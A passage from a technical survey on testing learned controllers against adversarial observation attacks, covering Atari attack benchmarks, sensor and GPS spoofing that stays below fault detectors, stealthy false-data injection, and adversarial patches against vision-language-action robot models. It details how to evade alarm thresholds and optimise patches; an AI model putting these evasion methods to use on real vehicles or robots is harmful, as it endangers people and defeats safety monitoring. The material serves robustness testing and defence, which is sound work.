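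On Atari games, which have much larger observations, SA-RL barely lowered the controllers' scores. In Pong, with a DQN controller and ε = 0.0002, the score was 21 without an attack, 20 under SA-RL and −21, the lowest possible, under PA-AD. MinBest, which needs no training, lowered it to −10. In RoadRunner, SA-RL lowered the average score only from 46,278 to 43,615, while PA-AD reduced it to zero. Both methods had the same number of training steps, so SA-RL learned too slowly here but might have found these attacks with more training.

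Planning added little where a per-step attack was already severe. In Seaquest, the per-step attack MinBest with momentum cut the DQN controller's score from 10,650 to 2,337, and PA-AD, which plans, cut it to 2,304. Against a Pong controller trained with A2C, a relative of A3C, the scores were −11 and −13. Planning helped more in Boxing, where the per-step attack cut the score from 96 to 52 and PA-AD cut it to 19.

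### Planning without the controller

Qiaoben and colleagues found a simpler way to plan. They first train a separate "deceptive policy" to get the lowest possible return in the environment, by rewarding it for everything that the controller's task penalises. During the attack, they use PGD or FGSM to change each observation so that the controller's action is as close as possible to the deceptive policy's.

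The first stage doesn't involve the controller, so one deceptive policy can be used to attack many controllers. Training that policy can also be quick. In the Atari tests, the deceptive policies trained for 1 million steps, while the DQN controllers trained for 10 million and the A2C controllers for 40 million. The second stage still needs each controller's gradients.

The two-stage attack lowered the return more than SA-RL did on three of four simulated robots: −841 against −493 on Ant, 112 against 637 on Hopper, and −30 against 880 on the walker (with a budget three times as large as in the table above). SA-RL again lowered the return more on HalfCheetah, to −658 against −315 for the two-stage attack.

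These tests also show that a well-planned attack may need a stronger optimiser than FGSM. A DQN controller for the game BeamRider scored about 2,250 without an attack. A version of MaxDiff cut this to 451 with FGSM and 526 with ten-step PGD, so the extra steps did not help. When the target was the deceptive policy's action, FGSM cut the score to 308 and PGD cut it to 7. With the same kind of target, however, FGSM did more damage than PGD to an A2C controller for Qbert. Each figure averages only five episodes.

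The weakness of this approach is that the deceptive policy doesn't account for the budget. If state A had a fourth action that ended the episode with −20, the deceptive policy would choose it, even if no false observation within the budget could make the controller take it. The attack would push towards action 4 and fail, and the controller might still take action 1 and get 10. SA-RL and PA-AD train against the controller itself, so they can learn that they can't induce action 4 and push towards action 2 instead. The theoretical advantage that Qiaoben and colleagues prove for their attack therefore holds only if the budget is large enough to make the controller imitate the deceptive policy closely.

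### Attacks on selected steps

An attacker that plans ahead sometimes does best by leaving an observation unchanged. Qiaoben and colleagues give a grid world in which the shortest path to the goal and the path to the trap both go right from the same cell. An attack that always pushes the controller away from its preferred action makes it less likely to go right there, and so less likely to reach the trap. SA-RL can avoid this problem by outputting a perturbation of zero, and PA-AD by choosing the controller's own action as the target.

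Strategically timed attacks also skip some steps, but mainly to be harder to notice. Lin and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack* (2017). It alters an observation only when the controller scores its best action above its worst by more than a set threshold, because a wrong action probably matters most then.

The attacker applies this rule to each moment separately, so it can miss a plan that takes several steps. In the example, the values of the best and worst actions differ by 5 in state A and by 19 in state B. With a threshold of 10, the attacker would wait for B. But without an attack in A, the controller takes action 1 and never reaches B, so the attacker never acts and the return stays at 10. MinQ is more effective, lowering the return to 5.

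*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* found that timing had mixed effects in tests on the game Breakout. A DQN controller scored 356 without an attack. When the attacker had access to the controller's weights, FGSM lowered the average score to 34 and a strategically timed attack lowered it to 58. When both attacks were transferred from a substitute controller, the timed attack was more effective, lowering the score to 68, compared with 118 for FGSM.

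An adversary can learn when to attack if it receives a fixed penalty for each observation it alters. In the example, the two-step plan lowers the return by 20 and alters two observations, so it is worthwhile as long as the penalty is less than 10 per observation. Raising the penalty in steps shows how the damage depends on the number of altered observations, which is useful if the real system would notice frequent errors.

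### Perturbations that can change only slowly

Real sensor errors often drift, so a test may limit how much the perturbation δ can change between steps:

‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖ ≤ η

Here η is the largest allowed change, and the usual limit ε on the perturbation's size still applies. Liang and colleagues call such perturbations temporally coupled. The attack on the ANYmal robot had such a limit and still made the robot fall.

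An error that changes slowly can do more harm than a constant one. The cart in the first section settled 0.13 from its target under a constant error, and swung 0.47 to either side when the error jumped between −0.1 and 0.1 in time with its motion. If the error can change by at most 0.07 per second, it needs about 2.9 seconds to go from one extreme to the other, about half the cart's natural period. An error that rises and falls steadily in time with the cart still makes it swing about 0.30 to either side, more than twice the displacement from a constant error.

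Planning matters more when the error can change only by a limited amount per step, because each perturbation restricts the next one. Suppose the limit is 0.1. In state A, any error between −0.1 and −0.05 triggers action 2, and in state B, any error of at least 0.05 triggers the bad action. An attack that uses its full budget in A, as FGSM tends to, starts at −0.1 and can reach only 0 in B, so the controller takes the good action. An attacker who plans ahead uses −0.05 in A and can then reach the 0.05 needed in B.

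To learn this, the adversary must receive its previous perturbation as an extra input. For Ant, this doubles SA-RL's input from 111 numbers to 222. The adversary can output the change in the perturbation, which the software clips to η before it clips the total perturbation to ε.

Every temporally coupled attack is also allowed under the ordinary budget, so the worst-case return with the extra limit can't be lower than the worst-case return without it. If a coupled attack lowers the return more than an uncoupled attack with the same ε, and the difference is larger than sampling error, the uncoupled attack did not find the worst case.

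### Learning from recorded attacks

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) presents the advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT), which learns from recorded episodes instead of interacting with the controller during training. In these episodes, a simpler attack, such as FGSM or random noise, disturbed the controller, and the recordings contain the states, perturbations, actions and rewards.

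For every recorded perturbation, AAT estimates an advantage A, which is the extra damage over the whole episode compared with what is typical in that situation. Such estimates can be far too high for rare situations, so the method compresses them:

Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

With λ = 1, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.5, 9 becomes 0.9 and 99 becomes 0.99, so a few greatly overestimated perturbations can't dominate the training.

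A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then learns to generate perturbations from the recent history and the desired advantage. It processes three windows of history, by default the last 5, 10 and 20 steps. During the attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage achievable in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation meant to produce that advantage. This takes 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds per observation, compared with 4 to 10 for a gradient attack in the same tests. A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds between actions, so the attack would fit easily.

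The table gives average scores in Breakout over ten runs. TSGE also steers the controller towards a deceptive policy, and AdvRL-GAN trains an image generator by reinforcement learning. All the attacks in the black-box columns used a substitute controller.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 426.6 | 355.8 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 40.6 | 118.3 | 130.3 |
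| PA-AD | 46.4 | 65.7 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| TSGE | 6.4 | 34.3 | 43.7 | 89.4 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 32.4 | 38.2 | 40.6 | 48.2 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 20.2 |

AAT gave the lowest score in 7 of 8 Breakout comparisons, which included controllers trained by two other algorithms, and in 8 of 12 comparisons against defended Pong controllers. The paper claims an overall gain of only about 3% over earlier reward-based attacks, so Breakout is a favourable case. In a simulated football game, gradient attacks often made the player with the ball lose control of it, while AAT tended to make the player pass to an opponent, which gave the other team a chance to score.

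The paper attributes AAT's success partly to its use of history, and PA-AD's weaker results to perturbations that don't depend on earlier ones. This explanation is incomplete because, if the controller has no memory and the attacker receives the full state, the theory behind SA-RL guarantees an optimal attack that depends only on the current state. History can't make the worst case worse in this setting, though it may make a good attack easier to learn.

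PA-AD's results are also odd because it did less damage than FGSM in both white-box columns. Sun and colleagues found the opposite in their own Breakout test, in which a controller trained by A2C scored 86 under MinBest and 44 under PA-AD. The two papers used different budgets and controllers, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, PA-AD's director could have learned to do at least as well as FGSM in most situations, and a likely reason it didn't is that it was trained too little or with poorly chosen settings.

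### How an undertrained adversary creates false confidence

A poorly trained adversary may do no more damage than noise, and the result then looks the same as a strong attack on a robust controller. If the undefended Pong controller had been tested only with SA-RL, which is optimal in theory, it would have seemed robust, with a score of 20 out of 21. PA-AD could make the same controller lose every point within the same budget.

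The planning example shows how an adversary can get stuck. Early in training, it triggers the bad action in B only with some probability q. Action 2 then gives an average return of 9 − 19q, while action 3 always gives 5. Action 2 is better for the adversary only if q exceeds 4/19, or about 21%. Below that, the adversary learns to prefer action 3, so it rarely visits B and gets little practice at triggering the bad action there. Training settles at a return of 5, the same as MinQ's, and the learning curve is flat, as if the adversary had finished learning.

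Poor training data can have the same effect on AAT. One experiment trained it on sets of 20,000 episodes recorded under attacks of different strengths. The DQN controller for Seaquest scored 2,385 without an attack. AAT lowered that score to 360 when it learned from episodes in which FGSM had cut the score by more than 80%. When it learned from episodes with random perturbations, which had done less damage, it lowered the same controller's score only to 2,326, or 98% of the clean score.

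Even a large search can miss the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues tested 28 controllers, most with some defence, and trained 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries for each. Robust Sarsa, which doesn't plan, still reduced the controller's average return more in 5 of the 28 cases. One was an undefended walker with memory, which averaged 1,259 under Robust Sarsa and 1,523 under the best SA-RL adversary. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but an optimal adversary would do worse than Robust Sarsa only by chance.

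A large search can also make an attack look slightly stronger than it is. Suppose 200 equally strong adversaries each play 50 episodes against the controller, and the controller's average reward against each has a standard error of 60. The lowest of the 200 averages will typically be about 165 below the true average. Running the adversary with the lowest average again on new episodes removes this error.

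A tester can check the attack method by training an adversary against a controller known to be fragile, such as an undefended one for the same task, with the same settings and amount of training. If that adversary also does little damage, a good result for the controller under test is almost no evidence that it is robust. If it makes the fragile controller fail, the training procedure works at least in that case, although a defended controller may be harder to learn to attack. Training several adversaries from different random starting weights also helps, since one run may settle on a weaker attack than another finds.

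## Sensor spoofing and false sensor data

Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor a false but plausible signal, such as a satellite navigation signal that puts a vehicle 20 m east of its true position. Unlike the attacks in the previous sections, spoofing doesn't depend on finding errors that the network handles badly, because a controller can choose the right action for a false position and still hit a wall. Failing hardware produces many of the same signals, so one set of tests covers both faults and attacks.

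A typical ε-bounded test changes every reading slightly and lets the errors jump from step to step. A spoofer usually controls only one or two sensors but can shift their readings much further and hold the error for minutes. The false readings also have to be consistent with each other, or a fault detector may reject them.

A false sensor reading affects every controller input calculated from it. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tests a drone whose controller receives the positions of the goal and a moving obstacle relative to the drone, along with the obstacle's velocity. If the satellite fix is wrong by 2 m to the east, both relative positions shift by 2 m to the west and the velocity stays the same. PGD could shift the goal west and the obstacle east, which no false fix can do. A tester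 should therefore add the error to the simulated sensor and let the software recompute everything that depends on it, instead of editing the network's inputs directly.

### Signals to test in simulation

Six simple signals cover most faults and many attacks. In the table, x(t) is the true value at time t and d is a false offset.

| Signal | Reading at time t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | x(t) + d | A satellite position that is 5 m too far east for the whole flight |
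| Slow drift | x(t) + d(t), where d(t) changes slowly | A gyroscope whose zero point wanders |
| Replay | Values from an earlier recording | Last night's tank levels, shown while the tank fills |
| Frozen value | x(t₀), the value at some earlier moment t₀ | A lidar scan that has stopped updating |
| Dropout | No value | A satellite receiver under a bridge |
| Delay | x(t − τ), the value τ seconds ago | A camera-based position that arrives late |

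Papers use different names for these signals. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which tests forecasting models rather than controllers, uses "drift" for a constant offset and cites aerospace work with offsets of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value. A test report should therefore give each signal's formula as well as its name.

Noise, bias and drift have very different effects. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (Zhang, Peng and Bai, 2025) models all three for a gyroscope, which measures how fast a satellite turns. Noise is a new random error at every step, bias is one random error that lasts the whole episode, and drift is a bias that changes by a small random amount at every step. The noise and the bias have the same standard deviation, 0.1° per second. If an estimator finds the satellite's angle only by adding up these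 readings every 0.1 seconds, a bias of 0.1° per second makes the angle wrong by 10° after 100 seconds. Noise of that size typically makes it wrong by only 0.3°, because most of the random errors cancel.

The typical size of sensor drift grows with the square root of time, so it doubles when an episode lasts four times as long. A short test therefore understates the damage.

A frozen reading cuts the feedback loop. If a vehicle's position reading freezes when the vehicle is half a metre left of its target, the controller keeps steering right long after the vehicle has passed the target. If the reading freezes when the vehicle is at the target, the freeze has no effect until something pushes the vehicle away. Because the effect depends on when the reading freezes, a test needs to start the freeze at more than one moment.

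The effect of a sensor dropout depends on what the software substitutes for the missing reading. If it repeats the last value, the dropout becomes a frozen reading. If it sets the drone's relative goal position to zero, the observation is the same as if the drone had reached its goal.

A tester can attack lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, by delaying, freezing or dropping whole scans, or by adding or removing objects. A false object has to stay at a fixed position in the world while the vehicle moves and hide whatever is behind it. Random errors in each distance measurement have neither property, so they test the controller's tolerance of noise but are a poor test of its response to a false obstacle.

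Process sensors measure quantities such as temperature, pressure or gas concentration in a plant or building. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) includes a rule-based ventilation controller that rejects readings below 380 or above 5,000 parts per million and readings that jump by more than 800 from the last valid one. When the controller has no usable estimate, it switches on ventilation once a zone is half full.

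These checks catch spikes and broken sensors but miss frozen or slowly drifting readings. A reading that freezes at 600 passes both checks indefinitely, even as the air gets worse. One that drifts down by 5 per measurement also passes until it nears the lower limit. A dropout mainly tests the fallback rule. The study gave every controller the same occupancy, weather, drift and noise in each run. A tester can pair clean and attacked runs in the same way to avoid mistaking the effect of a busy day for that of an attack.

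### Why persistent errors do more harm

Suppose a vehicle moves along a line with velocity u, so dx/dt = u. Its position sensor reads x + d, where d is a false offset, and its controller steers towards x = 0 by setting u = −k(x + d), with k > 0. If d is constant, the vehicle stops at x = −d, so it misses its target by the full offset whatever the value of k. The sensor then reads zero, as if the vehicle had reached its target.

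If the offset instead oscillates as d cos(ωt), the vehicle swings to either side by

k / √(k² + ω²) × d

With k = 1 and ω = 10 rad/s, this is 1/√101 ≈ 0.1, so the vehicle moves by only about a tenth of d because the error changes direction before the vehicle has gone far. An error that flips sign at every step, 50 times a second, moves the vehicle by about 1% of d either way.

An offset that grows slowly does nearly as much harm as a constant offset of the same size, but without a sudden jump at the start. If it grows at r metres per second, the vehicle follows it with a lag of r/k metres. With r = 0.1 and k = 1, after a minute the offset is 6 m and the vehicle is 5.9 m from its target, but the sensor reading is only 0.1 m.

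Making the controller less sensitive helps only against the fast errors. Halving k to 0.5 halves the swing at ω = 10, but a constant offset still moves the vehicle by the full d. The vehicle also takes twice as long to settle. A defence that trains a network to change its action less when its readings change slightly may have the same limitation.

Some systems are more sensitive to oscillating errors than to constant ones. The cart in the first section has momentum, so it moved much further when the error changed in time with its motion than when the error was constant. A test needs to include constant offsets, slow drifts and oscillations near the system's natural frequency.

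Delay can also make a stable controller unstable. If the vehicle's position reading arrives τ seconds late, the vehicle swings ever more widely once kτ exceeds π/2 (about 1.57). With k = 2, the limit is a delay of 0.79 seconds, so a test at 0.5 seconds would miss this failure and one at 1.5 seconds would find it.

Checking the delay that the simulator applies is therefore important. *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection test for robot arms directed by a language model, requested delays of 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. The simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner first requested an observation, so it applied a delay of 0.5 seconds at all three levels. Equal results at the three levels would have looked like robustness to longer delays.

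### Staying below the alarm

Many vehicles and plants compare each reading with a prediction and raise an alarm when the two disagree. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey, describe the industry's methods for detecting attacks on satellite positioning, radar and lidar as relatively mature. A tester who ignores such a detector may report failures that the real system would have prevented. To include it, the tester looks for false readings that

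maximise ‖xₜ − x̄ₜ‖ at some time t, subject to |yₜ − ŷₜ| ≤ h at every time t

Here xₜ is the true position under attack, x̄ₜ is the position without an attack, yₜ is the false reading, ŷₜ is the detector's prediction and h is the alarm threshold. For a drone near obstacles, the tester might minimise the distance to the nearest obstacle instead. A learned adversary can learn to satisfy the constraint if every alarm reduces its reward or ends the episode. The temporally coupled attacks in the previous section limit how fast the error changes, but they don't require the readings to match a prediction.

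An alarm threshold may limit how fast the error grows without limiting how large it gets. Suppose an estimator predicts a vehicle's position from its last estimate and its measured speed, then corrects the prediction by a fraction L of the gap between reading and prediction. An attacker who holds that gap at h moves the estimate by L × h at every reading. After N readings, the estimate is wrong by

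N × L × h

With L = 0.1, h = 1 m and ten readings a second, the error grows by 0.1 m per reading and reaches 60 m after a minute, even though no gap exceeds 1 m. An ordinary ε test that limits the error in each reading to 1 m would never reach 60 m.

A second position sensor that the attacker can't alter limits the error. If the estimator also corrects its prediction by a tenth of the gap to that sensor, the error stops growing at 1 m, where the two corrections balance. The tester therefore has to decide which sensors the attacker controls before interpreting the result.

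The type of detector matters too. A cumulative-sum detector adds up small gaps that a simple threshold would ignore:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − c)

Here eₜ is the size of the current gap, ν is its normal average, and c is a small allowance that keeps the sum near zero in normal operation. Suppose the system measures gaps in standard deviations, with ν = 0.8 and c = 0.2. A threshold of 2.58 gives a false alarm on 1% of normal readings, and an attacker who holds the gap at 2.5 stays below it. But the cumulative sum rises by 1.5 per reading and passes an alarm level of 15 after about ten readings. The attacker can avoid this alarm indefinitely only by keeping the average gap at or below 1, so the error can grow only 40% as fast.

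*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors, including a cumulative-sum detector, on a DQN controller for LunarLander. Several reliably detected altered observations, but delayed observations remained difficult to detect. One reason may be that delayed observations are real but out of date.

The benchmark adds observation errors to recorded episodes after the flight, so the controller never acts on them. If the controller did act on delayed readings, the vehicle might begin to swing from side to side, which could make the delay easier to detect. A constant offset can become harder to detect, because the controller moves the vehicle until its readings look normal again. A test of detection therefore has to feed the false readings to the controller during the flight.

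Attackers can use slow drift to evade conventional detectors. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025), earlier work by Panda and Guo, examines an attack that gradually moves a drone's satellite-derived position away from its true path. Their detector estimates at each step how long ago the statistical pattern of the monitored data last changed, and treats a recent change as a sign of attack.

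### When no detector can help

For some systems, a better detector can't solve the problem of false sensor data. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, call an attack stealthy only if no detector could do better than a random guess. They show that a fully informed attacker can do serious damage with such an attack if small differences between two runs grow when nothing controls the system and shrink quickly when the controller is running. A balancing robot is a typical example.

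A one-dimensional system shows how this works. Suppose it follows

xₜ₊₁ = 1.1 xₜ + uₜ

so any error grows by 10% per step unless the controller corrects it. The attacker subtracts sₜ from the reading, starting with s₀ = 0.01 and increasing it by 10% per step. The controller receives yₜ = xₜ − sₜ, and these readings satisfy

yₜ₊₁ = 1.1 xₜ + uₜ − 1.1 sₜ = 1.1 yₜ + uₜ

The false readings follow exactly the same equation as real ones, so a detector could find only the initial change of 0.01, which sensor noise can hide. The controller keeps y near zero, so the true x stays near s, which reaches 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100.

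The calculation doesn't depend on how the controller chooses uₜ, so the attack works equally well on a neural network. The attacker needs full control of the reading and the correct growth factor, but not the network's weights or gradients. If the factor were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the hidden error would shrink toward zero.

### Training a network to find undetected attacks

Real systems rarely follow such a simple equation. In *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to generate false sensor signals for a simulated inverted pendulum, car and quadrotor. All three systems had conventional rather than learned controllers and used an extended Kalman filter, an estimator that combines a model's prediction with new measurements.

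The detector computes

gₜ = zₜᵀ S⁻¹ zₜ

where zₜ holds the gaps between measured and predicted values and S describes how much these gaps normally vary and how they vary together. A gap in a precise sensor therefore counts for more than an equal gap in a noisy one. The alarm sounds when gₜ exceeds a threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of normal steps. An attack succeeds if it pushes the estimation error past a chosen size while keeping the probability of an alarm at or below 1% on every step.

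This constraint is hard to optimise directly, so the training minimises the average of

gₜ − δ × (estimation error)²

over many simulated runs, where δ sets how much damage counts relative to stealth. The true state is unknown to the attacker, who therefore measures the error as the distance between the true sensor reading and the reading that the estimate implies. Each stage of training also includes the costs of earlier time steps. Otherwise, the network could learn an effective attack for the present step that would have raised the alarm earlier.

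One type of network receives the current measurements and the estimator's last state, while the other, a recurrent network with its own memory, receives only the measurements. When trained over 170 time steps, both types made the pendulum fall over in all 100 trials without exceeding the alarm limit. An attack designed from a linear model of the pendulum reached a tilt of 22.5° every time, but 45° in only 14% of trials and 60° in none. Its predictions became less accurate as the pendulum moved away from upright, and the resulting discrepancies revealed the attack.

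The length of training mattered as much as the method. For a car travelling at 25 m/s, the attack altered only the readings of sideways position and heading. Attack networks trained over 200 steps pushed the car 1 m from the lane centre in nearly every trial but never 4 m. Those trained over 700 steps pushed it 10 m away in every trial. A tester who stopped at 200 steps would have concluded that the detector kept the car close to its lane.

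The quadrotor was harder to attack, even though the attacker altered every sensor. After 800 training steps, the first type of network moved it at least 1.5 m sideways in 51% of trials, while the recurrent network did so in 1%. Khazraei and colleagues also caused collisions in CARLA, a driving simulator, by altering only the car's satellite position data. The detector's signal jumped only when the car hit something.

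The detector in these tests raises false alarms unusually often. At the quadrotor's 100 readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about one false alarm every second. A real system would have to raise the threshold or respond only to repeated alarms, and either choice changes what an attacker can do. Khazraei and colleagues say their results extend to detectors that combine several steps, but their experiments used the single-step version.

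### A drone with an autopilot's fault detector

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) takes its limits from PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. PX4 computes a test ratio from the gap between the satellite reading and its own estimate. It ignores a reading when the ratio exceeds 1, and it can treat a long series of ignored readings as a sensor failure or an attack.

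The learned controller receives a depth image, which records distances to nearby surfaces, and the distance and direction to the target. One network combines these inputs, so the same view of an obstacle can lead to different actions depending on where the target appears to be. Jung and colleagues argue that this makes the controller vulnerable, because a false position changes the target's apparent distance and direction even when the depth image is correct.

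They tested the autopilot and the controller separately. In the autopilot simulation, false readings moved the estimated position while the test ratio stayed below 1. From this they derived a limit on the position shift of 0.1 m every 0.1 seconds. In a second simulator, they applied shifts within that limit to the learned controller's position input, always in the same direction. With the obstacle 100 m away and the target 150 m away, the drone hit the obstacle both when the target was directly behind it and when the target was 30 m to the side.

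This attack needs the drone's true position but not the controller's weights or gradients. If the error grows by 1 m per second, it reaches 50 m in 50 seconds, so even a small tolerance for each reading can allow a large total error. Jung and colleagues also tested an attack on a system with no detector, searching for a false position that would make the controller choose a harmful action. That version also needs the depth image and the controller's response to each candidate position.

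The results come from example flights and don't include success rates. Testing the two parts separately also leaves out their interaction. When the controller reacts to a false position, the drone accelerates differently, which affects the autopilot's predictions and possibly the test ratio. The speed limit is also uncertain, because one passage describes a shift in latitude equivalent to about 11 m per second instead of 1. A tester should measure the limit on the estimator that the controller will use.

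### A drone that avoids moving obstacles

Panda and colleagues asked whether training against gradient attacks also protects a controller from satellite spoofing. Their simulated drone flies to a fixed goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The undefended controller uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method that trains a critic alongside a controller with continuous actions.

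In their own method, Panda and colleagues start with a controller already trained against interference with its actions. They then expose it to PGD perturbations of its observations, raising ε from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25. At each stage, training keeps the critic's prediction errors similar to those from the previous stage, so that its value estimates don't change abruptly as the attacks get stronger. They chose the controller saved at ε = 4 for the comparisons.

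The tests used two kinds of spoofing. Constant spoofing adds the same position error throughout the flight. Obstacle-luring spoofing shifts the reported position away from the nearest obstacle, so the obstacle seems farther away than it is. This attack starts only when the drone comes within a set distance of the obstacle and gets stronger as the drone approaches.

The simulation limits the luring attack to keep it gradual. The attack can shift the position by up to 8 m and the velocity by up to 2 m/s. The position error can change at a rate of up to 1.2, and that rate can change by up to 0.85 per unit of time. If these last two limits are in metres and seconds, the error takes a little over 7 seconds to reach 8 m. These limits don't apply to the constant attack, which starts at full size.

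Each test ran for 100 episodes at several traffic densities. Under constant spoofing, an episode counted as a success if the drone reached its destination within 500 steps.

| Controller under constant spoofing | Episodes that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Adapted on gradient perturbations | About 99–100% |
| Undefended DDPG | More than the best robust baseline, but far fewer than the adapted controller |
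| Best robust baseline | About 20–24% |
| Three other robust baselines | Almost none |

The robust baselines had trained against interference with their actions or against perturbed observations. One of the three that almost always failed used the defence that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Its training allowed perturbations of up to ε = 4, but this didn't prepare it for the constant position error. Reduced sensitivity to the readings may have contributed to the failure, since in the vehicle example a smaller k slows the approach without reducing the final error. Too little training could also be responsible, since this baseline had only 40 episodes.

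The luring attack rarely stopped the drones from arriving, so Panda and colleagues compared reward and flight time instead. The adapted controller received the highest reward, and its median flight took up to about 22% fewer steps than the best robust baseline's.

They also measured how much farther away the nearest obstacle seemed than it was, by subtracting the smallest true distance from the smallest reported one. This gap was smallest for the adapted controller, which they interpret as a sign that it represents the risk more accurately. But the attacker sets the position error, and the controller can't correct it. The gap may have been smaller because the drone stayed away from obstacles, since the attack is weak or inactive at a distance. That would still be useful behaviour, but it wouldn't show that the controller had recognised the false position.

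The near-perfect success rate under constant spoofing also needs careful interpretation, because the controller receives only relative positions and a constant error shifts the goal and the obstacles together. The controller cannot tell where it really is, so, like the vehicle above, it should miss its goal by the full offset. Its high success rate suggests that the offset was small compared with the distance that counted as arrival, or that the simulator judged arrival by the false position. In a separate comparison of training settings, the offset was 0.05 units, a tenth of the distance within which the reward counts the drone as having arrived.

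Success doesn't measure safety either, as Panda and colleagues point out. A drone can come dangerously close to an obstacle and still arrive within 500 steps, while a cautious one may run out of time. When they compared training settings, they did count conflicts with obstacles, and the controller saved at ε = 4 had the lowest median. But that comparison included only versions of their own method and its starting controller, under an offset of 0.05 units. They also chose the ε = 4 controller for how well it avoided obstacles, apparently in this same spoofing test, so the later spoofing tests weren't entirely independent of that choice.

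The paper proves that the change in return stays bounded if the critic's prediction errors under a new attack resemble those from the final training stage. The proof doesn't guarantee protection against spoofing in advance, because the errors can only be compared after running the new attack.

All the flights were simulated, and the comparison relies on Panda and colleagues' own versions of the competing methods. Running 100 episodes with one trained controller shows how that controller behaves, but another controller trained with the same method might behave differently. Panda and colleagues list tests with independently trained copies as future work. The undefended controller's lead over the robust baselines could therefore be specific to these training runs. It is a reason to include spoofing in a test, but it doesn't show that robust training generally makes controllers more vulnerable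 to spoofing.

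## Visual attacks on camera-driven controllers

Many learned controllers act on camera images. An attacker can try to mislead one by putting something in front of the camera instead of altering the numbers that enter the network. Tests of such attacks need a different kind of perturbation budget from ε. Unlike tests of pixel attacks, they also need a control condition in which an ordinary patch of the same size is put in the same place as the adversarial one.

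### Why pixel budgets suit cameras poorly

An l-infinity budget with a small ε lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while a printed sticker changes only a few pixels but by any amount. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels, a common size in tests, covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image. Because the patch can turn a black pixel white, an l-infinity budget that included it would need an ε of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows every possible image.

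Small pixel budgets also exclude ordinary changes in lighting and camera position. If a lamp brightens the whole image by a tenth of the scale, every pixel changes by about 25 times the budget of 1/255 in the earlier tests of robust game controllers. If the camera moves enough to shift the image by one pixel, a pixel on the edge of a white cup against a black table can change by the full scale, though a person would hardly notice.

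Tests of camera-driven controllers limit the physical quantities an attack can change. For a patch, the tester limits the size and position and allows only colours a printer can produce. For an object texture, only the surface colours can change. For natural changes, the tester sets a range of brightness, contrast, blur or camera angle.

### How a patch is optimised

A patch has to keep working while the arm moves, the light changes and the camera records it from new angles. The attacker therefore collects many images o₁ to o_B from recorded runs and looks for a single patch p that minimises

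(1/B) Σ_b L( π( C(o_b, p, T_b), ℓ_b ) )

Here C pastes the patch into image o_b, T_b sets the patch's position, angle and brightness, and ℓ_b is the written instruction, if the controller takes one. The loss L is low when the controller's action suits the attacker. At each update, the attacker draws new images and transformations, changes the patch's colours to lower the average loss, and clips the colours to the allowed range.

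Suppose patch A shifts a gripper's movement by 5 mm per control step in one view out of ten and has no effect in the others. Patch B shifts it by 2 mm per step, in the same direction, in all ten. An attacker who optimised on that one view would choose A. But if the controller doesn't correct the error, then over 50 steps spread evenly across the views, A pushes the gripper 25 mm off course and B pushes it 100 mm.

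The loss depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack pushes the action away from the correct one and succeeds if the robot fails in any way. A targeted attack minimises the distance to an action the attacker has chosen, such as standing still. It needs its own measure of success, because a robot that drops a cup has failed without necessarily doing what the attacker wanted.

### Vision-language-action models and the ordinary-patch control

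Recent patch tests mostly attack vision-language-action (VLA) models, which map camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup", to robot actions. For a single arm, an action usually has seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Many of the tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose four suites of manipulation tasks are called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

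*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making patches that look like ordinary pictures. The method adds noise to a normal image, then removes it step by step with a pretrained image generator (a diffusion model). After each step, it adjusts the image to bring the robot's action closer to the target. In the white-box setting, it computes this adjustment from gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the predicted actions, so the method tries 2,048 noisy variants per update and favours those with the lowest loss. With 100 updates, one patch takes about 205,000 queries.

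The main experiment attacked OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, in simulation.

| Condition | Failed runs, average of four suites |
|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% |
| Ordinary patch, not optimised | 39.5% |
| Optimised patch, white-box | 100% |
| Optimised patch, black-box | 86.0% |
| Rival black-box patch | 42.3% |

Without the second row, a tester would attribute 18.8 percentage points of extra failures to the rival attack, but an ordinary patch causes 16 of those points. The rival patch did less harm than the ordinary one on the Object suite (36% against 38%) and the Long suite (60% against 67%). The conclusion about the white-box patch doesn't change, though optimisation accounts for only 60.5 of the 76.5 points of its effect.

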